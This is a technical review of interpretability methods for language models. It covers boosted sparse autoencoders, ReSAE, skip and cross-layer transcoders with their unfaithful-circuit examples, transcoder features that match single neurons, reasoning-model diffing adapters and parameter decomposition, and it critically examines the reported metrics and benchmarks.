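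| Method | Explained variance | Active features | Loss recovered | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE | 0.920 | About 950 | 97.8% | 0.581 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.948 | About 2,700 (target) | 97.8% | 0.268 |
| Naive bagging | 0.974 | About 7,600 | 99.97% | 0.633 |
| Boosting | 0.995 | About 2,700 | 100.0% | 0.583 |

The boosted ensemble left less than a tenth as much variance unexplained as the expanded SAE and recovered essentially all of the model's cross-entropy. The expanded SAE recovered no more cross-entropy than the single one. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that sequential training captures parts of the activation that a single SAE misses, and the cross-entropy result shows that the language model uses much of what the later stages restore. However, correcting a mistake in the first SAE would also restore cross-entropy.

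The high explained variance is less impressive given the number of active features. On Gemma 2-2B, the boosted ensemble used about 2,700 active features to reconstruct activations with 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary containing each coordinate axis and its opposite would reconstruct every activation exactly with at most 2,304 of its 4,608 atoms active, yet reveal nothing about concepts. The ensembles for the other two models also used more active features than dimensions, with roughly 790 for 512 dimensions in GELU-1L and 1,024 for 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M.

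Gadgil and colleagues report sparsity as the fraction of all features that are active. On Gemma, this fraction falls from 5.9 percent for the single SAE to 2.1 percent for the ensemble. But the ensemble has eight times as many features, so the number of active features a person would have to inspect for each input nearly triples.

The SAEs for Pythia-160M use the TopK encoder with $k = 128$, so the eighth SAE can still use 128 features on whatever the first seven left unexplained, even if that is very little. The Gemma SAEs are instead trained with a penalty on active features, and the seven later ones averaged about 250 active features each, compared with 950 for the first.

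The expanded SAE had about 2,700 active features, so by the same arithmetic it could in principle have reconstructed everything, but it reached only 0.948. It was evidently far from the best joint fit, so it is a poor guide to which boosted features would survive joint fitting. Boosting also has a more powerful encoder. Its concatenated decoders form one large dictionary, but its activations come from eight encoders, each applied to the residual left by the previous ones. The expanded SAE computes all its activations in one pass. Running an iterative encoder on the expanded SAE's dictionary would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

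### Stability across runs

The stability measure is each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature from the other training runs, averaged over all features. Stability is hard to achieve in wide SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features.

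In that context, the boosted ensemble's 0.583 is encouraging. If the runs started from different first SAEs, features that only corrected one first SAE's quirks should match poorly across runs. But errors that every run repeats, such as a tilt toward a common child concept, would still produce matching corrections.

The score is an average over all eight stages, and the appendices give no figures for separate stages. The first SAE supplies an eighth of the features and scores about 0.58 on its own, so the other seven must also average about 0.58. They would have the same average if their scores fell evenly from 0.78 to 0.38. Gadgil and colleagues plot the ensemble's stability as they add SAEs, but a single late SAE has little effect on the ensemble's average. If the eighth SAE's features scored 0.2 below the average of the first seven, the ensemble's score would fall by only 0.025.

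The large difference from the expanded SAE's 0.268 may be due more to width than to residuals. Each SAE in the ensemble has about 16,000 atoms, while the expanded SAE has about 129,000. Bagging, which uses equally small SAEs but no residuals, was the most stable method.

### Interpretability, concept detection and spurious cues

Automated interpretability scores rose with boosting from 0.690 to 0.863 on GELU-1L, from 0.840 to 0.852 on Pythia-160M, and from 0.803 to 0.814 on Gemma 2-2B. If the test draws features evenly from a boosted ensemble, about seven-eighths of them come from the later stages. The scores are therefore decent evidence that residual-trained features are no harder to describe than ordinary ones. But they don't rule out features like "dog but not labrador", which would also be easy to describe.

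For concept detection, Gadgil and colleagues picked the single feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, then trained a classifier on it. On Pythia-70M, boosting scored higher than the base SAE on news topics (0.759 against 0.733) but lower on identifying programming languages (0.682 against 0.711) and the language of European Parliament documents (0.920 against 0.938). They suggest that boosted features can be too specific to edge cases in the training data.

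The ensemble includes a first-stage SAE of the same kind as the base SAE, so the drops probably do not mean that the ensemble lacked good features. More likely, the selection rule picked a feature from a later stage that had a large average difference but classified new texts less well. With five features instead of one, boosting beat the base SAE on three of four tasks. Its lead over the expanded SAE was at most 0.009.

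Gadgil and colleagues reported their clearest practical gains in removing spurious cues. They trained a classifier to identify which of two professions a biography described, using data in which, for example, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then zeroed the 20 features most closely tied to gender and tested the classifier on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data. The results on Gemma 2-2B were as follows.

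| Professions | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.406 | 0.154 | 0.594 |
| Architect and journalist | −0.391 | −0.339 | −0.528 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.206 | 0.291 | 0.415 |
| Attorney and teacher | −0.126 | −0.252 | 0.237 |

Boosting did best on three pairs, but on the fourth it made the classifier worse than either alternative did. Removing features is more relevant to distinct structure than reconstruction is, because it tests what individual features do. But the test is questionable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the SAEBench version, spurious correlation removal (SCR). When the test removed ten features, two of the four SAEs scored worse as they trained. When it removed many features, scores on artificial data were negatively correlated with how well the SAEs had recovered the known features.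 Chanin recommends against using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

The measured effect of removing a feature from a boosted ensemble can also depend on whether we rerun the later stages. If we set the tilted dog atom to zero on a plain dog but keep the second stage's correction, $(0.084, -0.277)$, the activation contains a negative amount of labrador, because the error that the correction offset is gone. If we instead rerun the second encoder after the removal, its input is a larger residual, and it may restore part of what we removed.

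RAVEL, another SAEBench test of causal effect, checks whether changing a few features can alter one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. In Chanin's audit, its main score varied little between repeated runs on the same SAE. On Gemma 2-2B, the base SAE scored 0.736, the expanded SAE 0.747, the boosted ensemble 0.752 and the bagged ensemble 0.763. Bagging scored highest without using residuals, so boosting's gain is more likely to come from having more features than from training on residuals.

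### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval and colleagues considered a different problem, which arises when researchers train SAEs separately at several layers. The residual stream carries most of its content forward from layer to layer, so these SAEs learn much of the same information. If researchers replace the activations at all those layers with reconstructions, the errors can interact in ways that tests on one layer do not predict.

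ReSAE reconstructs the chosen layers in order. The first layer has an ordinary SAE, apart from centering and scaling, and each later reconstruction combines the prediction from the previous one with the new SAE's output:

$$\hat x^{(m+1)} = A_m\,\hat x^{(m)} + c_m + \hat r^{(m+1)} .$$

On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers and between 40 and 320 active features per layer, ReSAE explained less variance than ordinary SAEs at every setting (0.780 to 0.864, against 0.823 to 0.902). But it preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received activations from the unmodified model. With 320 active features, replacing all four layers gave a cross-entropy of 2.398, close to the unmodified model's 2.260.

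In a harder version of the test, the replacements are made in sequence, so each SAE receives activations altered by earlier replacements. Ordinary SAEs then did better with few active features, and ReSAE did better with 160 or more. On Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active features and three spacings between layers, ReSAE raised cross-entropy by 0.743 to 1.093, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371. ReSAE roughly halved the increase, although 0.743 is still a large one.

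Poduval and colleagues interpret ReSAE's lower explained variance but better cross-entropy as a sign that it uses its atoms for directions that matter for the model's next computation. That may be right, and it fits the earlier evidence that variance is a poor guide to what affects behavior. But a simpler mechanism could produce much of the same result. An ordinary SAE must represent everything carried forward with a few active features at every chosen layer, and it loses some of it each time. ReSAE sends the predictable part through the affine map, which has no sparsity limit.

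The map also lets a later reconstruction use earlier features. With seven chosen layers and 160 active features at each, an ordinary SAE reconstructs the last layer from 160 features, while ReSAE uses 160 from that layer plus up to 960 from the layers before. Both methods use the same total number of active features across the seven layers, so the comparison is fair when all seven layers' activations are replaced with reconstructions. But someone explaining only the last layer's activation has many more features to consider with ReSAE.

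### Overinteraction

To measure whether the replacements combine predictably, Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction. Let $\Delta_S$ be the rise in cross-entropy from replacing a set of layers $S$ together, and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ the rise from replacing layer $\ell$ alone. Then

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}} .$$

A value of zero means that the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages. On Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially with few active features. ReSAE's values were much closer to zero once it had at least 80 active features.

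A negative value means that the joint replacement does less damage than the individual replacements do in total. Suppose two layers carry the same fact, and both SAEs lose it. Each replacement alone raises cross-entropy by 0.3, and both together also raise it by 0.3, because once one replacement has removed the fact, the other does no further damage. The overinteraction is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Ordinary SAEs have large negative values, as expected if their dictionaries fail on the same carried-forward information, which supports the claim that the dictionaries are redundant.

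Replacements can have an overinteraction near zero and still do a lot of damage. Two replacements that raise cross-entropy by 0.4 each and by 0.8 together have an overinteraction of zero, yet they do more damage than the pair in the previous example. With 80 active features on Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE was already much closer to additive than ordinary SAEs, but it had not yet overtaken them on cross-entropy in the sequential test. Additivity is still useful for credit assignment because it lets each layer's replacement be assigned a share of the damage regardless of which other layers were replaced.

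### Which layer gets the shared credit

ReSAE's features did well in sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognize a concept from only a few features. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy with a single feature was 0.840, compared with 0.786 for ordinary SAEs. Chanin estimates that single-feature differences above 0.035 exceed the noise from repeating the test, though that estimate comes from one Gemma 2-2B SAE. Removing the predictable part therefore seems to concentrate some concepts in fewer features. Ordinary SAEs usually beat ReSAE on SCR on Pythia-1.4B, but given Chanin's audit, that result is as weak as evidence as boosting's wins on the same test.

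ReSAE credits the earlier layer with whatever an affine map can predict from it. This is a convention, so these results do not show which layer a concept belongs to. Replacing one of two correlated predictors with its residual in a regression involves the same choice. The order is less arbitrary in a network, because the layers are computed in sequence and a later layer cannot affect an earlier one. But a map that predicts an activation may not describe how the network produced it.

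Suppose an early layer represents "French text", and a later layer computes "legal document" for the first time, adding it at strength 1. In this dataset, legal documents occur only in French and make up half the French texts, and nothing else in the early layer helps predict them. The best affine map then predicts a strength of 0.5 for every French text. The residual along the "legal document" direction is 0.5 for legal documents and −0.5 for other French texts.

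The decomposition credits half of the new feature's strength to the early layer, which had no part in computing it. Since SAE activations can't be negative, the later SAE needs a second atom, pointing the opposite way, that fires on French texts that are not legal documents. This atom corrects the affine map's prediction, just as "dog but not labrador" corrected the tilted atom.

Lower similarity between ReSAE's atoms does not rule out such corrections. At 80 active features on Pythia-1.4B, atoms' average similarity to their nearest neighbors fell from 0.222 to 0.189. Subtracting shared content would tend to lower this figure whether or not the remaining atoms represent distinct structure.

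Another convention is to subtract the earlier activation unchanged. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the difference $x^{(m+1)} - x^{(m)}$ is exactly what the layers in between added. In the example, this difference contains the whole "legal document" feature at strength 1 and no correction for other French texts. It would also contain content that the later layers only rescaled or erased, which an affine map can remove.

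## Transcoders: how credit moves between features and layers

Training an ordinary transcoder adjusts all its features together to match an MLP's output, so no feature is fitted to the errors left by an earlier, frozen one. This removes the effect of fitting order, but credit can still go to the wrong component because the joint fit only has to produce an accurate sum with few active features, and several different sparse sums can often express the same function.

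Transcoders seem to divide credit better than SAEs when the correct decomposition is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model built so that each MLP output is the sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of 8,192. Each method had 8,192 features, enough to recover the dictionary exactly. The transcoder scored better on every metric in every configuration, even though the SAE had the easier task of reconstructing its own input. An ordinary language model, however, may not have a single correct sparse decomposition.

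### A linear path beside the features

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a second route from input to output. Their skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

With $k$ active features, a plain transcoder can respond to small changes in at most $k$ input directions at once, whereas an MLP usually responds to many more. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no sparsity limit, so it can fit the roughly linear part of the MLP's behavior. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and train together.

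The table shows how much the language model's cross-entropy rose, in percent, when each method's reconstruction replaced an MLP's output.

| Model and active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50 | not reported | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60 | not reported | 0.53 |

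On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder damaged predictions more than the SAE did, but adding a linear path to make a skip transcoder reduced the damage to below the SAE's. The linear path did not make the features harder to describe. With 32 active features, the fuzzing score was 74.6 percent for the SAE, 85.4 for the transcoder and 86.4 for the skip transcoder. Paulo and colleagues think the features can capture what matters because the linear path removes the need to use them to approximate a linear map.

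The features then fit what the linear path leaves, much as ReSAE's features fit what an affine map leaves. Training the two parts together does not prevent corrections. Suppose one output of an MLP is $\text{ReLU}(x)$, where $x$ is positive on 80 percent of inputs. A plain transcoder can use a feature that fires whenever $x$ is positive. A skip transcoder has another exact option, because

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = x + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

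The transcoder can send $x$ through the linear path and use a feature that fires when $x$ is negative to cancel the result. This feature is active on only 20 percent of inputs, so a sparsity penalty favors this solution. With TopK, its infrequent activation frees a slot for another feature. A label based on the inputs that activate this feature would describe exactly the cases in which the MLP outputs zero.

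This correction would also remain after refitting, since it is part of the joint optimum. Paulo and colleagues left analysis of the skip matrix to future work, so their results don't show how common such features are.

### Memorizing an input

Credit can also move among the features of a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate:

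$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random inputs, the transcoders found these two features for each coordinate. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. At a repetition rate of 5 percent, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributed

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b),$$

which recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$. The three ordinary features that should have fired there rotated so that they stayed off. One active feature now did the work of three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. How strongly the transcoder memorized $p$ depended on the product of the repetition rate and the weight of the penalty.

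The layer itself gives $p$ no special treatment, so the transcoder gets the right output by the wrong method. Olah proposes detecting this with the Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. If $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the layer and the memorizing feature both return $p$ on input $p$. But raising the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output of the real layer, whereas the memorizing feature raises all three. On these three coordinates the Jacobians are

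$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we treat each matrix as one long vector, their cosine similarity is 0.58. This measure is called Jacobian alignment.

Adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorizing feature, but some ordinary features stayed slightly rotated. Olah offers the result with low confidence and notes two problems. A feature with large weights and a very negative offset can change the Jacobian while barely firing. In a model with superposition, neurons that serve several features also add small terms to the true Jacobian, and a good transcoder may correctly omit them.

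Olah also points out that a per-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the real mechanism, because it must reproduce the model's state after every layer, using a single nonlinear step per layer. Cross-layer transcoders loosen that constraint.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the price of a decoder

A language model often strengthens the same concept over several consecutive layers. Separate transcoders need a new feature for it at each layer, which makes circuits long and repetitive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one feature can write to many layers. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP outputs are

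$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts all the layers' encoders and decoders jointly to reduce the squared error summed over layers, plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

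where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is a single long vector made by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with its CLT reconstruction. They tested the replacement model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The two models' most likely next tokens matched on 50 percent of these prompts, a higher rate than with per-layer transcoders. The researchers caution that even a replacement model corrected to give identical outputs on a prompt may use different mechanisms from the original.

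The penalty increases only slightly when a feature writes to additional layers. If a feature has one decoder vector and $c\,\|W_{\text{dec}}\|\,a = 2$, its penalty is $\lambda\tanh(2) = 0.964\lambda$. A second decoder vector of the same length multiplies the joined norm by $\sqrt2$, so the penalty rises to $\lambda\tanh(2.83) = 0.993\lambda$. A separate feature in the later layer would add $0.964\lambda$, about 33 times as much as the extra decoder vector. A TopK activation limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder vector doesn't count toward the limit.

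### The XOR network

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show how this can misrepresent a computation. They set the weights of a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The answer is true only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

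and the second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

When $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and when $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ equals 1. The sum $e + f + g + h$ reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, so $i$ equals 1 only in that case. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), both with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and fired only when the answer was true, as the real neuron does.

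The CLT used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them corresponded to the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four responded when a pair matched and canceled wrong contributions from the first four. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with something close to a lookup table.

If we erase $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the residual stream after the first layer, the real network returns 0 on every input. But the CLT still predicts 1 on the four true combinations, because its first-layer features write the answer directly. The CLT assigns all the credit for the answer to the first layer, even though the network needs its second layer to produce it.

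The example is stronger evidence that joint training allows this rewrite than that sparsity requires it. On average, 1.25 of the real network's five neurons are active per input, while this CLT used about two features, so the true circuit is sparser by a simple count of active parts. But the tanh penalty is not a simple count, and training is not guaranteed to find the best solution under either measure.

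### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

If extra decoders carry little penalty, CLTs trained on real models should rely too much on early layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, even though their layers were also trained together. Cross-layer writing therefore caused the shift, rather than joint training or something peculiar to GPT-2's first layer.

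The second test used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. For each of a few dozen prompts, Lange and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence each other and the output. They then added up the positive contributions by layer. The running total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers.

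A faithful CLT would also shift some credit toward early layers, since it is meant to represent a persistent concept once, where it first appears. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature really persisting from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as a shortcut past the layers in between. Neither result shows how much of the shift is a mistake, but the GPT-2 result is cleaner because both transcoders had nearly the same training setup.

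One example of the disagreement involves the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. The model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer circuit combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Lange and colleagues generated 20 new texts containing such lists, and the verb features fired as expected on 11 of them and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license.

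Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT's circuit. The features in that circuit led back mainly to the first two layers, which suggested that the model had simply memorized the sentence. The per-layer circuit suggested instead that the prediction came in large part from general grammar, with memorization adjusting the result. The suppression experiment supports the per-layer account, because it shows that the verb directions affect what Gemma predicts. But a direction can change the output without being part of the usual computation, and they accept that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

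They suggest penalizing the sum of the norms of a feature's decoder vectors, so that the penalty for $n$ equal vectors is about $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. They considered this the most promising remedy but had not tried it. A reader who used summed norms while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

The shape of the penalty may explain why. If the norms are still summed inside the tanh, the second decoder in the earlier calculation raises the penalty only from 0.964λ to $\lambda\tanh(4) = 0.999\lambda$, because the tanh has already leveled off. One feature with two decoders is therefore still penalized less than two features. Giving each layer its own tanh term would remove this difference, because a second equal decoder would then add as much to the penalty as a second feature.

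### Does a shortcut matter if the answer is right?

Readers raised two objections to the XOR example and one to the license case study. One reader asked for an input on which the CLT and the XOR network disagree, such as a value other than +1 or −1, because they thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but argued that a faithful circuit must do more than predict correctly. If one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, both can get every answer right, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

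The other objection to the XOR example was that a single layer can compute the whole function, so it may not matter whether the CLT shows one step or two. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that the point of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task. The same reader thought the license example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange answered that the loss encourages such omissions, and that more case studies were under way.

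For credit assignment, the intervention on $e$ to $h$ partly settles the dispute. Either account can be used to predict the network's answers on the 16 inputs, but the CLT gives the wrong result for someone trying to change the answer by editing the intermediate values. Lange's multiplication example is harder to settle, because two programs that give the same output on every input can be told apart only by inspecting their intermediate steps or intervening on them.

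### Transcoder features that match single neurons

The toy examples have a known mechanism. For a real MLP, one available reference is its own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many transcoder features copy those neurons.

In the models they studied, neuron $i$ multiplies two linear readings of its input, one of them after a nonlinearity:

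$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x\big)\,\big(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)} \cdot x\big).$$

A neuron's strongly positive activations respond mainly to the input direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and its strongly negative ones to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, so each neuron counts as two possible features. A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder have high cosine similarity, usually above 0.7, to the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron.

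Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features were usually a small part of the dictionary but fired often. In one dictionary two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, for example, they made up 9 percent of the features and 64 percent of the activations (with a threshold of 0.6). They made up a much smaller share of the active features in early layers.

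The neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features alone scored about 0.05.

Part of this gap is expected because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms from individual neurons, so features selected for resembling neurons should align with it better. The low score of the remaining features is more informative, since a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should also improve the match somewhat. The alignment of 0.3 is also low, although a transcoder with few active features could not reach 1.

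### Seeds and starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer that differed only in random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had one with a similar encoder and decoder. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recur | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
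|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 94% | 5% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features. The million-feature dictionary had about as many recurring features as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron twice, once for each sign (20,480).

Many of the other features had hardly moved in training. The median cosine similarity between a feature's trained encoder and its random starting direction was about zero for neuron features but 0.48 for the rest. For two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions, the similarity is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. A description of a feature that hardly moved therefore partly describes its random initialization.

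Initializing the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of them with a neuron similarity above 0.5 from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. A dictionary can therefore resemble the neurons closely without fitting worse, but the resemblance can also be left over from initialization rather than needed to fit the data.

The pattern is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders. In one with about 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Most of its live features also moved well away from their starting directions. The claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong for these transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the recurring non-neuron features as unexplained.

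### What the other features contribute

Some non-neuron features are useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and chose the best single feature for each. In a Gemma Scope transcoder, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the word pair 75.6 percent of the time, while this almost never happened for neurons.

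In another example, Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 fired on that word, but none responded only to "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to color words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". Orthogonal matching pursuit approximated the decoder of one of these features using four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the nearest neuron alone. The transcoder seems to have combined ambiguous neurons into a clearer unit, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such units.

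An experiment on addition shows how hard it is to call the remaining features artifacts. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same directions. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons and 24 matched them only loosely.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
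| 24 loosely matched | No noticeable change |
| 63 closely matched | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude from the second row that the 24 loosely matched features are artifacts of incomplete training, but the last two rows suggest otherwise. After the other 63 are removed, removing the 24 causes a further loss of 44.6 percentage points. The two groups seem to compensate for each other, so the credit depends on the order of removal, as it did for correlated predictors. If we take the change in the second row as zero, Shapley averaging gives the loosely matched features 22.3 points of the total loss of 63.7.

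Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two public CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a hint that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result fits the XOR example, but a concept that several layers really computed together would not match a single neuron either.

Their main results are also limited to per-layer transcoders for base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. The Jacobian test measures responses to very small changes, so it provides little evidence about larger interventions. They also found that an MLP reduced to its strongest neurons, followed by a trained linear map, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. But they trained that map partly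 on the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction alone.

### Fitting the difference between two models

The target of a sparse component can also be a real change in a network. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied what reasoning training does to a language model. They kept the original model's MLPs frozen and trained a transcoder $T$ beside each one, so that the sum

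$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h)$$

would imitate the MLP of the model after reasoning training. This looks like stagewise fitting, but the frozen part is an exact copy of an earlier network, so it contains no approximation error for $T$ to absorb.

The difference was simple enough that adapters worked with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer and token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 13.6 percent of tokens with the sparsest adapter, 9.2 percent with the densest, and 28.5 percent with the original MLPs and no adapters.

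All the adapters train together, so a later one could learn to correct an earlier one's errors. Hu and colleagues tested for this by using adapters in only some layers and the reasoning model's own MLPs in the rest. The output error fell steadily as they used fewer adapters, which is evidence against this kind of compensation.

Even so, a feature of the difference need not represent a new concept. About 48 percent of the features resembled those of any language model, 37 percent responded to technical content, and only 9 percent related directly to reasoning behavior. If training changed only the direction or size of an existing output, the adapter would still need a feature for it. Interventions made credit easier to assign. Removing the 2.5 percent of features traced to hesitation words such as "wait" cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

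### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of imitating its outputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ reads one input direction and writes one output direction. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

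As in any additive decomposition, an exact sum does not determine how credit is divided among the parts, so the method also tests the effect of removing parts. For each input, a trained function estimates which parts are necessary. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the model's output. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

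This rule targets corrections. Suppose two parts cancel each other on some input. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unnecessary parts at once could label both unnecessary. Removing only one does change the output, so the stricter rule counts both as necessary on that input. Training also keeps the number of necessary parts low, which discourages such pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary per token. Keeping only the parts with nonzero estimated importance raised the model's cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94. Divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, deleting all the weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67. So some combinations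 of supposedly unnecessary parts still matter a great deal, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

They also found that their method reconstructed the model better than transcoders did at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that in larger models the decomposition becomes uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.

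## Attributing model behavior when part of it is error

Researchers explain why a model gave a particular answer by tracing how information passed through features from the prompt to the output. Features never reproduce the network's activations exactly, so part of every answer comes from the reconstruction error. Circuit methods therefore need one rule for crediting the features and another for handling the error.

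### Activation times effect

Suppose an output reads an activation $x$ through fixed weights $w$, so that it equals $w^\top x$. Writing the activation as a sum of features plus an error $e$ gives

$$w^\top x = \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top e .$$

A feature's credit is its activation $z_i$ multiplied by the effect of its direction on the output, $w^\top d_i$. For example, a feature with activation 2 whose direction raises the output by 0.5 per unit gets a credit of 1. The error gets the rest of the output, so the credits add up to the whole. Because this output is linear, removing a feature lowers it by that feature's credit whatever else we have removed, so Shapley averaging gives the same credits.

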